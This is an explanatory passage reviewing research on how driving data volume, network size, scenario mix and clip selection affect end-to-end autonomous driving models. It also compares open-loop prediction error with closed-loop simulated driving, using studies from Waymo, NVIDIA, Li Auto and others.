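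Naumann and colleagues tried three cameras instead of one on datasets of up to 1,024 hours, and the overall error barely changed. But on the 512-hour set, the error on lane changes and turns was 4–5% lower with three cameras. A front camera can't show a car alongside in the next lane, no matter how many hours it records.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, studied networks trained to copy drivers in Waymo's public data. They used a simple classifier to predict, from a network's internal numbers, where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. The overall advantage of using these numbers instead of the network's raw input stopped growing after about 10,000 nine-second scenes, or 25 hours. With more data, predictions kept improving for vehicles going straight, but improved much less for turning vehicles.

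Prediction error falls differently for different kinds of driving, so Dimlioglu and colleagues fit a separate curve to each group of clips, with its own limit and rate of levelling off. They then add clips from whichever group's curve is steepest at that point.

### Larger networks

Naumann and colleagues suspected that their network was too small to use all the data. It had 18.4 million weights, 11.2 million of them in ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network. They replaced ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, which brought the total to 31.5 million, and trained the larger network on the same training sets.

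The larger network needed about 3,000 hours of driving to match the best error of the smaller one, which took 8,192 hours. It needed 1,815 hours for lane changes and 2,597 for turns. At that level of error, making the network 1.7 times as large had about the same effect as using 2.7 times as much driving data. Part of the plateau therefore came from the small network, and the 6.6% limit reflects that network rather than the data.

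Larger networks don't always do better, though. Huang and colleagues at Cruise trained networks of 1.5 million to 1.4 billion weights. With up to 21 million segments, network size made almost no difference. With 42 million segments, larger networks did better up to about 12 million weights, and with 120 million segments, up to about 94 million. Beyond that, the loss levelled off and then rose, because the networks learned details of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones.

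A later study shows the same pattern with images. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one driving model with 50 million and 7 billion weights. After training on 700,000 video frames, the large version's average error was 22% higher than the small version's, but after training on 70 million frames it was 3% lower.

Waymo's researchers asked how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more data. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. Their networks received the positions and movements of road users, the road layout and the state of traffic lights, and predicted the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. The method works as follows:

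1. Fix a budget of computation.
2. Train networks of several sizes within it. A larger network needs more computation for each example, so it sees fewer examples.
3. Plot the loss against network size and find the lowest point of the curve.
4. Repeat for other budgets. The researchers trained 84 networks, from 900,000 to 118 million weights, across seven budgets.

The best network size grew in proportion to the computing budget raised to the power 0.63, and the best number of examples in proportion to the budget raised to the power 0.44. With ten times the computation, the best network is therefore about 4.3 times larger and is trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. When the number of examples doubles, the best network is about 2.7 times larger. These exponents describe how to split a computing budget, not how quickly the error falls, so they can't be compared with Li Auto's 0.188 or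 NVIDIA's 0.396.

The best driving networks were about 50 times smaller than the best language models for the same computation. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but have not tested either. Most of the data shows driving straight ahead, so a network needs many examples to see enough of the less common behaviour. Driving may also need less stored knowledge than language and more spatial reasoning, which a smaller network can do.

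The first explanation implies that driving networks have too few examples, which supports collecting more data. It also supports collecting more diverse data, since better sampling could supply the missing behaviour with fewer examples, as Baniodeh and colleagues point out. In either case, small networks respond quickly enough to run in a car, so a company can use the gains from more data directly.

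### Selected hours and raw hours

Waymo's 447,000 hours are about 55 times NVIDIA's largest set, but they were selected from a larger pool of driving. Baniodeh and colleagues sampled 30-second segments, then filtered them and removed near-duplicates so that the data would be "valid, interesting and diverse". The set includes busy junctions, construction zones, emergency vehicles and situations where cars and pedestrians have to work out who goes first. The result shows that more well-chosen driving data helps, but not what effect a million hours of unfiltered commuting would have. A company would have to record more than 447,000 hours to assemble a similar set, because some of the driving would be filtered out.

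The same is true of other large studies. Huang and colleagues chose their 120 million segments from a much larger store and balanced them between day and night and across regions. Li and colleagues balanced their 70 million frames across scenarios and added many dangerous events. The NVIDIA study comes closest to testing raw volume, because its researchers kept a mix similar to real-world driving, and it has one of the flattest curves. That fits the view that adding ordinary hours stops helping sooner, but the studies also differ in network, inputs and measure, so comparing them can't settle the question. A direct test would train the same network on filtered and on unfiltered data, with equal hours of each, at several dataset sizes.

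### Where the floor comes from

The loss of Waymo's models also flattened as the researchers increased computation, network size and data together. A formula with a constant term fitted the loss much better than a pure power law did. Baniodeh and colleagues can't tell whether the constant is a real limit.

Part of it must be real, because no network can know whether a given driver will overtake a slow lorry or stay behind it. The rest may come from the way the researchers built the experiment:

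- The networks receive only a simple description of the scene, such as each road user's position, size, heading and speed. They can't see that a car is indicating.
- The examples overlap. Each lasts 16 seconds, including history, and starts 1.5 seconds after the previous one, so neighbouring examples share 14.5 seconds. The 541 million examples come from 59.8 million segments, about nine from each.
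- The dataset may still be too small, or have the wrong mix of places and situations.
- Training passed over the same data more than once.

Better inputs or more varied data might therefore lower the floor, whereas more hours of the same kind might not.

*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (Besnier, Cao and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the effect of repetition in a different task, generating driving video from a first frame. The researchers trained networks on footage from 28 countries and separated training exposure, the number of clips a network sees including repeats, from the amount of unique footage.

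When a network of 135 million weights was trained on 12.5 million clips, counting repeats, cutting the unique footage from 5,500 hours to 55 raised the loss by only about 4%, from 0.0939 to 0.0980, even though the network saw each remaining clip about 200 times. The loss rose sharply only with 5.5 hours of footage, when each clip was repeated nearly 2,000 times. The lowest loss a network reached fell with size, from 0.147 for the smallest network to 0.078 for one with 1.1 billion weights.

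There are reasons to be cautious about treating this result as strong evidence against volume. Besnier and colleagues suggest that repeats work well here because training adds new random noise to a clip on each pass, so no two passes are quite the same. A network trained to copy a driver's path has the same target on every pass, so repeats may help it less. The loss is also an average over ordinary footage. At 30 miles per hour, 55 hours is 1,650 miles, which would probably contain no rare situations at Waymo's rate of about one rare mile in 3,100. The average could stay almost unchanged even if the network's predictions in rare situations became far worse. Besnier and colleagues also expect new footage to matter more for larger networks that train for longer.

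### What the network has to predict

Error can also plateau because of the form of the prediction. A network that outputs a single path and is trained to minimise the distance from the recorded path will predict the average of the possible paths. For a car behind a slow lorry, the average of overtaking and staying in lane is a path along the lane line, which no driver takes. More recordings only bring the prediction closer to that average.

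A diffusion planner starts from random noise and refines it into a path, so it can produce either choice. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), single-path planners did slightly better than diffusion planners on small training sets, but improved more slowly after about 8,000 scenes. The diffusion planners kept improving at the same rate up to the largest set, where they did much better. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their study, which mainly covered networks that learn an average path.

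Li and colleagues blame the plateau on how little a path teaches, which is also one of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's criticisms. A large network takes in whole images but learns only from a few numbers describing where the car went. They therefore trained some networks to predict images as well as paths, and compared two designs that represent images differently. The figures are average errors over three seconds:

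| Design and training task | 700,000 frames | 70 million frames | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design, paths only | 1.54 m | 1.48 m | 4% |
| First design, paths and images | 1.60 m | 1.06 m | 34% |
| Second design, paths only | 1.42 m | 1.11 m | 22% |
| Second design, paths and images | 1.34 m | 1.06 m | 21% |

Li and colleagues conclude that networks trained only on paths level off early, but only the first design did. It gained almost nothing from a hundred times the data until it was also trained to predict images. The second design kept improving without the extra task, and at 70 million frames predicting images lowered its error by only 4%. The test set has just 100 scenarios, all difficult, so small differences between the networks may not mean much, but the first design clearly needed the extra task to benefit from more data.

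### Miles of watching other vehicles

A test car also records the drivers around it, and in city traffic this may include dozens of drivers braking, merging and giving way for each manoeuvre the car makes. Baniodeh and colleagues measured how much this extra data helps training.

The researchers trained networks to predict the paths of eight road users, excluding Waymo's own car, then tested them on the car's path without further training. The networks predicted it reasonably well and improved with scale in much the same way as networks trained on the car's path. Training on ten miles of other road users' driving reached the same loss as training on two to three miles of the Waymo car's driving.

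If these values added up, a car that tracked five other vehicles for every mile it drove would collect observed driving worth 1 to 1.5 demonstrated miles, at least as much as it gets from its own driver. The study didn't test whether they do. Naumann and colleagues' network learned only from the path of the car carrying the camera, so it used none of this information, whereas Li Auto's network also learned to predict other road users.

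Observed driving could help a company with a large customer fleet, or one that buys dashcam footage, because the network could learn from everyone else on the road and the owner's bad driving would matter less. But Waymo's observations came from its own test cars, which measure other vehicles far more accurately than a dashcam does. The observed drivers were also on the same streets, at the same moments, as the car whose path the networks had to predict. Baniodeh and colleagues note this limit and suggest repeating the comparison with recordings from other kinds of vehicle. Ten miles of driving observed from ordinary customers' cars could be worth much less than two or three miles of a car's own driving.

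## Whether lower prediction error makes a better driver

The scaling curves for prediction error matter to a developer only if a network with lower error also drives better. Three of the teams that measured those curves also let their networks drive in a simulator, and their results conflict:

| Study | What grew | What the network receives | Closed-loop test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues (Li Auto) | Driving data | Camera images and lidar | 100 rebuilt scenes, five scores | Navigation and efficiency kept rising; safety and comfort slowed |
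| Naumann and colleagues (NVIDIA) | Driving data | Camera images | Two highway scenarios | Distance between failures stopped rising after 256 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues (Waymo) | Computation, along with network size and data | Positions of road users, road layout, traffic lights | 30-second scenarios picked for interest and variety | Failures kept falling |

### Three closed-loop results

At Li Auto, safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations, or roughly 1,500 to 5,000 hours. Rule-keeping improved unevenly. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which never directly penalises breaking a rule, so the network has to infer the rules from images and paths. They hypothesise, but did not test, that once a network fits paths fairly well, a slightly better fit rarely changes whether the car is safe, and further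 safety gains depend on the mix of data. They note that their closed-loop scenes do not match their open-loop test drives, so the two curves can't be compared point by point. With only 100 closed-loop scenes, each one accounts for 1% of every score.

NVIDIA's networks left the drivable area about once per kilometre, and training them on more than 256 hours of data didn't change that. At 100 km/h, once per kilometre is once every 36 seconds. The test was mostly lane keeping, and the largest training set held about 7,500 hours of it, so a shortage of rare events can't explain this result.

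The open-loop curve makes the plateau less surprising. As training data increases from 256 to 8,192 hours, the final displacement error given by NVIDIA's formula falls by only 16%. If the distance between failures had grown in proportion, it would have gone from 1 kilometre to about 1.2, a change that the results of two scenarios could easily hide.

For Waymo's test, Baniodeh and colleagues first briefly trained each of their forecasting networks to plan for Waymo's own car along a given route. Ten times a second, the network generated 128 possible paths, and the software chose one for the car to follow, favoring paths close to the others and adding a bonus for progress. Some of the surrounding traffic replayed recordings, and some reacted to the car. The researchers adjusted the progress bonus for each network so that all of them drove about equally assertively.

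A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled much farther or much less far than the human driver had. Two of those three conditions measure departure from the human driver, which is close to what displacement error measures. Part of the agreement between Waymo's open-loop and closed-loop results therefore follows from how failure was defined. The result also counts all failures together, so collisions alone may have fallen faster or slower. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance, but caution that their range of computation is too narrow to establish a power law.

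### Inputs, network size and design

The three tests differ in what the model observes as well as in how they define failure. Waymo's networks receive no camera images, so its simulator doesn't need to generate realistic ones. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey, cites research that attributes part of the gap between open-loop and closed-loop scores to differences between what a model observes in training and what it observes in the test.

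NVIDIA tried to rule this out by altering its training images so that the network would perform better on the simulator's images. It also tried larger versions of the part of the network that outputs the path, but neither change moved the plateau.

Waymo also enlarged its networks as it added data and computation, so its result doesn't show what more data would do for a fixed network. Li Auto, in contrast, kept one design and added data, as NVIDIA did for each of its two network sizes.

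Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found little connection between open-loop and closed-loop results because they compared models that differed in design, size and training objective. Any of these differences could change how well an open-loop score predicts closed-loop performance. Baniodeh and colleagues' own study at Waymo used a single simple design and changed only its scale.

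Comparisons between designs look much less orderly. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gathered published scores for seven models in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, a study supported by the German engineering company Bosch. The model with the lowest displacement error, 0.73 metres, had the second-worst closed-loop score, 37.7 out of 100. The model with the best closed-loop score, 65.9, had an error of 0.92 metres. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 means that lower error always goes with better driving, but the seven pairs in their table give about −0.14. With so few models, neither figure is reliably different from zero.

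Wang and colleagues found a much stronger correlation, 0.90 across eight models, for the score from NAVSIM, a public benchmark. NAVSIM also grades plans made from recorded moments, but it checks whether the car would collide, leave the road or fail to make progress, instead of measuring distance from the driver's path. The choice of open-loop score therefore matters a lot, although Wang and colleagues took the figures from different papers, whose models may not have been identical in both tests.

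Displacement error is a poor guide to safety partly because it has no direction. Half a metre towards an empty verge and half a metre towards a cyclist count the same. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, had people compare planned paths with the recorded driver's path in 151 difficult scenes from WOD-E2E and judge whether each plan added a danger:

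| Planner | Average error over 5 seconds | Scenes with an added danger |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% |

The planner with the lowest error was the most dangerous. The errors differ by only 7%, and VMA is the researchers' own planner, so the ranking of these three matters less than how often all of them added a danger. Sun and colleagues also found that larger errors went with more danger within one planner's output, but that the link was weaker between planners. That fits Waymo's account. A developer who trains the same design on more data can get some guidance from displacement error, but it is a weak guide to which of two different designs drives better.

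### How a small error becomes a failed turn

NVIDIA's researchers blame their plateau partly on distribution shift, when a model's own mistakes take the car into unfamiliar positions, but they did not test this. The theory behind it is a bound that *DriveMLP* (2026) quotes:

performance gap ≤ 2 × T² × ε

Here ε is the model's error rate per step in positions the human driver visited, and T is the number of steps. The bound grows with the square of T because a mistake is more likely to have happened the longer the car drives, and a mistake can spoil every step after it. A 30-second run at ten decisions a second has 300 steps. If ε is one in 100,000, a model that stayed in the recorded positions would make 0.003 mistakes per run on average, but the bound allows a gap of 1.8 steps' worth of performance. Driving ten times as long raises the bound a hundredfold. A model that can recover from its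 mistakes will do much better than the bound.

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested whether driving models can recover. They gave six published models 269 turns from three simulators that rebuild real drives. Four of the models had NAVSIM scores, and 86–95% of their plans for turns were acceptable on that benchmark. When the same four had to drive the simulated turns, they passed 9–68% of them, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient. Replays of the human drives passed 88–100% of the time.

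The models usually planned well from the human driver's positions. From those positions, one model, called garage, planned to be more than a metre off the human path two seconds later in 2–3% of moments inside a junction. This rose to 12% when garage drove itself. In failed turns, the car was typically still within about half a metre of the human path at the first bad plan.

The researchers then changed one thing at a time. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways at the junction entry made it fail one of 176 runs that it otherwise passed. Rotating it by 4 degrees made it fail 22 of 88 turns, always towards one side, which differed between models. If nothing corrects a 4-degree error, the car is 0.7 metres out of place after 10 metres, which an open-loop test would record as a modest error.

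They also tried to rescue failed turns, and compared each remedy with a dummy change of similar size:

| Suspected cause | Remedy | Failed turns rescued | Rescued by the dummy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The turn command comes too late | Give it 40 m before the junction | 2 of 39 | 0 of 40 |
| The route is inaccurate | Use points on the human path | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| The model replans too rarely | Make a new plan at every simulator step | 3 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
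| The car enters too fast | Cap its speed at the human driver's | 6 of 24 | 2 of 28 |
| The plan doesn't correct the car's heading | Rotate each plan by the heading error | 36 of 71 | 3 of 71 |

Correcting the heading fixed about half of the failed turns, typically with changes of only one or two degrees per plan. A real car could not make this correction, because it requires knowing the path a human would have taken. Gao and colleagues leave the question of entry speed open. They also found that one model planned about equally well on real and simulated images, which is evidence against image quality as the main cause in that case.

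A model can also pass an open-loop test while ignoring part of its input. One of the six, WA-JEPA, hardly uses its navigation command. In its training data, the command gave the correct direction for 97% of turns, but the car's recent motion was enough to predict 78% of them, and the images were enough to predict most of the rest. When the researchers set the command to "straight" in recorded scenes, the model still followed the driver's turn in 279 of 300. At a simulated junction where the road also continues ahead, the images don't show which way the car should go, and WA-JEPA tends to drive straight on. Training on more recordings of the same kind would still reward the model for predicting turns without using the command.

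If unfamiliar positions are the problem, training on them should help. Gao and colleagues took the lane-keeping model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and retrained 5% of its weights. Training on recorded human driving raised its pass rate in one of three simulators from 19% to 51%. Further training with DAgger, on positions from the model's own driving, raised it to 76%. Without the examples from its own driving, the final model's pass rate on turns was 9 to 15 percentage points lower across the three simulators.

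Pushing the car off its line, much like the artificial disturbances in the Lyft study, worked less well. The model learned to recover from the pushes and passed 23 of 27 disturbed turns, compared with 14 for a model trained equally long without them. But it didn't get better at ordinary turns in any of the three simulators. The positions that helped were the ones the model reached by itself, and human drivers can't supply those, however many miles they cover. This result comes from one model with most of its weights frozen, so it may not hold for others.

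The controller, the software that turns a planned path into steering and braking, can also cause failures. When Gao and colleagues changed the controller in one simulator, their model passed only half as many turns. A predicted path can also be close to the driver's and still be undrivable. If its points alternate 10 centimetres left and right of the true path every fifth of a second, the average error is 10 centimetres, but following it would take a sideways acceleration of about 10 metres per second squared, roughly the limit of a tyre's grip on dry road. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) describes a way of refining predicted paths to deal with such inconsistencies. The method took first place in a closed-loop driving contest.

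### What more data changes inside a network

Jeon and colleagues compared imitation learning with reinforcement learning as the number of training scenes grew, and then examined what the networks had learned. They used nine-second scenes without traffic lights or overpasses. Like Waymo's networks, theirs received positions and road layout rather than images. In closed-loop tests on new scenes, averaged over three training runs, they measured:

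| Training scenes | Imitation: hit a vehicle | Imitation: left the road | Reinforcement: hit a vehicle | Reinforcement: left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.3% | 35.2% | 9.1% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 10.7% | 11.4% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| 10,000 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| 20,000 | 6.0% | 7.7% | – | – |
| 80,000 | 7.3% | 6.5% | – | – |

The imitation network stopped improving after about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours, even though it received processed scene features. Clean inputs alone therefore can't explain why Waymo's failures kept falling. Network size might explain the difference, because the imitation network had 1.4 million weights at every data size. But a network of about that size can drive better than the imitation network did. The reinforcement-learning network, with 1.2 million weights, had about a third as many vehicle collisions after training on an eighth of the scenes.

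The comparison favours reinforcement learning in two ways. Its reward is closely tied to reaching the destination, which the test also measures, and it was trained through self-play, which may make the cars more predictable to one another. Training also ran for up to a billion simulated steps, so it involved far more driving than one would expect from the number of scenes.

Jeon and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the networks' internal numbers. Each network represents every vehicle in the scene as a list of 128 numbers. A linear probe uses weighted sums of these numbers to predict which of 64 squares around the car, each 12.5 metres wide, the vehicle will occupy. A probe this simple can't work out much by itself, so if it succeeds, the network's numbers already contain most of the information needed for the prediction.

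With 100 training scenes, the probe's advantage over one trained on the raw input depended little on how close the other vehicle would come to the car. With 10,000 or 80,000 scenes, the advantage was clearly larger for vehicles that would end up near the car, so more data had taught the network to disregard distant traffic. But among nearby vehicles, the probe did about as well for those moving away as for those closing in, although only those closing in are likely to cause a crash.

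Jeon and colleagues also looked at the seconds before collisions. Four, three and two seconds before impact, the probe gave only a weak, scattered signal about the vehicle the car was about to hit, and the signal became strong in the last second. At 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), the car covers 20 metres in that second, and even hard braking takes about 25 metres to stop it. The reinforcement-learning network showed the same late signal in its much rarer crashes. This analysis covers only collisions, so it misses any cases in which an earlier signal helped the car avoid a crash.

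In another test, the cars left the road more often and made less progress when other vehicles were removed from the scene, even though driving without traffic should be easier. The networks were apparently using other vehicles as a clue to where the road went, since the training data has few scenes with a single car. The effect shrank as the training data grew.

The researchers then tested whether better predictions would lead to better plans. The intervention works like this:

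1. Choose another vehicle and the square it should be predicted to occupy.
2. Take the probe's weights for that square, which form a direction in the space of the network's 128 numbers.
3. Add a multiple of those weights to the network's numbers for the vehicle, so that its predicted position shifts to the chosen square.
4. Run the rest of the network, and use another probe to read the path it now plans for its own car.

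In some scenes, they shifted the other vehicle's predicted position into the car's path to see if the plan would change to avoid it. In others, they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one. The third network in this table is SMART, a stronger imitation model from other researchers:

| Network | Plan adapted to a vehicle in its path | Plan improved after a corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|
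| Imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

The plans usually responded to the predictions, so late or wrong predictions probably cause some of the bad driving. The evidence for correcting mistakes is thinner, with only 34 cases. Jeon and colleagues also read the new plans through a probe instead of having the car drive them, so the experiment doesn't show how many crashes better predictions would prevent.

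Closed-loop averages can therefore hide rare failures, just as open-loop averages do. Ignoring distant traffic helps in almost every scene, so the average rises as the network learns to do this, even if it stays poor at predicting which of two nearby cars is about to cut in. A developer can't infer from a rising closed-loop average that the network is learning to handle danger from more miles. Supporters of collecting more data can fairly reply that 80,000 scenes is only 200 hours, and that the missing skill might appear with thousands of times more data.

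Published models with camera inputs have a similar weakness. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, took 246 real scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path, edited the pedestrian out, and compared the plans that six models made with and without the person. Where the pedestrian stood on the planned path, only 1.9% of the responses were genuine avoidance. The models ranked differently in these scenes than they did on displacement error. Yang and colleagues used recorded frames, so some models might still have braked as the car got closer.

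## What happens when the mix of training scenarios is changed

When the safety scores of Li Auto's networks began to level off, Zheng and colleagues suspected that the mix of training data now mattered more than the amount. To test this, they kept the training set at 2 million demonstrations but included more demonstrations of two scenarios the network handled badly. Other researchers have since compared ways of choosing which clips to train on.

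### Enlarging two weak scenarios

Zheng and colleagues sorted their demonstrations into 23 scenario types, using navigation data, lane markings, the movements of other road users and the car's own path. Going by their labels, the two weak scenarios were a lane change near a side-road exit and a move from a side road onto a highway. The table shows the open-loop error for each scenario as its share of the training set grew. The last column applies the Li Auto scaling formula to estimate how many extra demonstrations of all kinds would produce the same fall:

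| Scenario | Its demonstrations among the 2 million | Average displacement error | Fall in error | Extra demonstrations of all kinds for the same fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 4,972 | 0.788 | – | – |
| Lane change | 7,218 | 0.711 | 9.7% | 1.4 million |
| Lane change | 21,836 | 0.529 | 32.9% | 14.7 million |
| Joining a highway | 643 | 0.786 | – | – |
| Joining a highway | 1,485 | 0.653 | 16.9% | 3.4 million |
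| Joining a highway | 2,569 | 0.593 | 22.8% | 5.9 million |

The lane-change data grew 1.5-fold and 4.4-fold, and the highway data 2.3-fold and 4-fold, though Zheng and colleagues describe these increases as doubling and quadrupling. The last fall, from 0.786 to 0.593, is 24.6%, slightly more than they report.

Targeted data appears to be far more efficient than ordinary data. Adding 1,926 demonstrations of joining a highway, about 14 hours of driving, improved performance in that scenario as much as the formula predicts for 5.9 million ordinary demonstrations, or about 44,000 hours.

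This comparison is rough. The formula describes the average error over all kinds of driving, and the error on one rare scenario may fall faster or slower. The larger figures also extend the formula well beyond the 4 million demonstrations that Zheng and colleagues trained on. They chose these two scenarios because the network did badly on them, so there was more room for improvement. They don't report what happened to the other 21 types, although replacing at most 1% of the training set probably did little harm to performance on them. The test was also open-loop, so it doesn't show that the car would join a highway more safely.

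Quadrupling only the highway-joining demonstrations cut the error on highway joining by about as much as the formula predicts for quadrupling the whole dataset. If the formula holds for this scenario, nearly all the benefit of a larger dataset came from the extra examples of the scenario itself, which would explain why targeting works.

Training on selected scenarios greatly reduces the amount of training data needed, but it reduces the driving needed to collect that data much less. If cars join a highway in 643 of every 2 million demonstrations, a company has to record about 6 million more demonstrations to find another 1,926 examples. Those recordings would take about 45,000 hours of driving, or 1.35 million miles at 30 miles per hour. Tesla's customers drive that far with FSD switched on in under an hour. A small test fleet would need years, unless it could send its cars to junctions where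 they join highways. A large fleet therefore makes it easier to build a selective training set.

### Scenarios left out of training

Zheng and colleagues also found evidence that data volume matters. They trained the network on 21 of the 23 scenario types, leaving out steering around an obstacle on a highway and waiting to turn. They then tested it on the two missing types, keeping only test drives that didn't overlap with any other type.

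With 50,000 demonstrations, the network's error on the two missing scenarios was larger than on similar ones it had trained on. With 700,000 and then 2 million demonstrations, the gap narrowed quickly, and the error on the highway obstacles fell below the error on some scenarios in the training set. Zheng and colleagues call this combinatorial generalisation. The training data included fast highway driving and cars steering around obstacles at low speed, and the network could combine the two. The data also included turns and queues at red lights, which it could combine in the same way.

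This weakens one assumption in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's proof, that learning one rare case doesn't help with the next. Learning one does help when a rare scenario is made of common parts. A scenario with a loose horse has fewer common parts, and the experiment covers only two scenarios, both familiar to any driver. The lane change and the highway entry were in the 2-million set from the start, but the network still did badly on them, so data volume alone doesn't fill every gap.

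Some of the variety that helps a network generalise may not require human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that increasing the number of training scenarios from 10 to 50,000, while keeping the amount of human driving data fixed, greatly improved how simulated cars drove on new maps and among replayed human traffic. Each scenario supplied only a road layout and the vehicles' starting positions and speeds. These are cheaper to collect than demonstrations, so a company without a large fleet can also obtain this kind of diversity.

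### Choosing clips by their next gain

Zheng and colleagues picked their two scenarios by hand. MOSAIC, a method that Dimlioglu and colleagues at NVIDIA published in April 2026, automates the decision about what to add next. It starts from a trained network and a pool of unused clips:

1. Divide the pool into clusters of similar driving. The main experiments use the four cities in the data: Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore and Las Vegas.
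2. Rank the clips in each cluster by the network's current driving score on them, apparently with the worst first.
3. Add a few hundred clips from one cluster, train briefly and measure the change in the score. Do this twice for each cluster, with different numbers of clips.
4. Fit a curve to each cluster's results.
5. Add clips one at a time, always from the cluster whose curve promises the largest gain from its next clip.

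The curve in step 4 is:

gain = a × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

Here n is the number of clips added from the cluster, a is the maximum gain the cluster can provide, and τ sets how quickly the gain approaches that maximum. The first τ clips provide 63% of the maximum gain, and the first 3τ clips provide 95%.

Suppose a suburban cluster has a = 2 points and τ = 1,000, while a city-centre cluster has a = 1 and τ = 200. The suburban cluster can eventually add twice as many points, but its first clip adds only about 0.002, against 0.005 for the first city-centre clip. MOSAIC therefore starts with city-centre clips. Each one adds slightly less than the one before, and after 183 of them the next would add slightly less than the first suburban clip. From then on, MOSAIC selects about five suburban clips for every city-centre one.

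A budget of 1,000 clips ends up split into about 681 from the suburbs and 319 from the city centre, for a total gain of 1.78 points. Taking 500 from each would give 1.70, and taking all 1,000 from the suburbs would give 1.26. In this example, having both kinds of driving matters much more than the exact proportions.

In the larger of the two experiments, MOSAIC first took clips mainly from Boston and Singapore. After about 500 clips, it took most of them from Pittsburgh, whose curve rose more slowly but kept rising. Las Vegas had the smallest gains and levelled off early, so MOSAIC began taking clips from it only after about 2,500, when the curves for the other three cities were also flattening.

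### Random choice, variety and MOSAIC

Dimlioglu and colleagues compared five ways of choosing clips, including random choice, which is closest to adding volume. Coreset selects only for diversity, repeatedly adding the clip whose internal network features differ most from those of the clips already chosen. Uncertainty selection picks clips for which the network spreads its probability over many paths. Chameleon, originally designed for language models, weights each cluster of clips by comparing the clusters' average features.

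They used two pools. OpenScene is ordinary recorded driving, while Navtrain is a version of it without the trivial scenes. The score, out of 100, is an extended version of NAVSIM's, with nine checks:

| Method | OpenScene, 250 clips added | OpenScene, 4,000 | OpenScene, 8,000 | Navtrain, 400 | Navtrain, 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding clips | 72.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Random | 72.8 | 80.4 | 82.3 | 86.7 | 89.4 |
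| Uncertainty | 70.8 | 73.5 | 75.6 | 86.1 | 89.0 |
| Coreset | 76.3 | 83.6 | 84.5 | 87.1 | 89.8 |
| Chameleon | 73.0 | 82.9 | 84.4 | 87.0 | 90.1 |
| MOSAIC | 77.4 | 84.3 | 85.0 | 88.2 | 90.3 |

More data helped with every selection method, but the choice of clips also mattered a lot. On OpenScene, 8,000 random clips gave a lower score than 4,000 clips chosen by Coreset.

With 4,000 OpenScene clips, Coreset also closed about 84% of the gap between random choice and MOSAIC, without any pilot runs or fitted curves. MOSAIC led Coreset by 0.5 to 1.4 points at every OpenScene budget. At the smallest budget, MOSAIC's results varied by about 1.6 points between training runs, so its lead there is uncertain. The clearest result is that a varied selection beats a random one.

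Careful selection helped less on Navtrain, which already excludes dull scenes, than on OpenScene. MOSAIC beat random selection by 0.9 points with 2,400 clips on Navtrain and by 3.9 points with 4,000 clips on OpenScene. Selection helps most when the pool contains a lot of ordinary driving, as a customer fleet's recordings do.

Choosing uncertain clips did worse than choosing clips at random. On OpenScene, adding the first 250 clips lowered the score. Dimlioglu and colleagues don't investigate why, but the ambiguity that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe is a plausible cause, since another recording of an ambiguous choice doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

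Dimlioglu and colleagues report that MOSAIC needs up to 82% less added data than random selection. On OpenScene, roughly 700 clips chosen by MOSAIC matched 4,000 random ones. The network started with 1,000 clips in both cases, so the reduction in total training data is closer to two-thirds. Interpolation between the reported scores gives about 3,200 MOSAIC clips to match 4,000 chosen by Coreset, only about a fifth fewer.

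MOSAIC also matched the score from training on all of Navtrain's pool with 42% fewer clips. That pool holds only 4,141 ten-second clips, or 11.5 hours of driving, and MOSAIC needed 2,400 of them, which is less than five hours fewer. Even the OpenScene pool is only about 88 hours long. The NVIDIA and Li Auto curves still fall steeply at these sizes, so a company with 30,000 hours could see a much smaller or a much larger benefit.

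The curves were reasonably accurate. MOSAIC assumes that the gains from separate clusters add up, and on Navtrain this overestimated the final score by up to 1.5 points, compared with a total improvement of about 6 points. The assumption would hold less well if the clusters overlapped. Dimlioglu and colleagues also tried clusters based on written descriptions of the clips, such as calm streets, pedestrian crossings and rain. MOSAIC did about as well with these clusters as before, but Chameleon did worse than random selection.

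The pilot runs take computing time, so other methods were more efficient at small budgets. At the largest budget, MOSAIC matched Coreset's best score with 16% less computation, including the pilots. Ranking the clips also requires detailed labels of the objects around the car, because the driving score is calculated from them. None of the three simpler signals tested, including the network's ordinary training error, gave a similar ranking. A company whose customers send back unlabelled video would have to label it automatically first.

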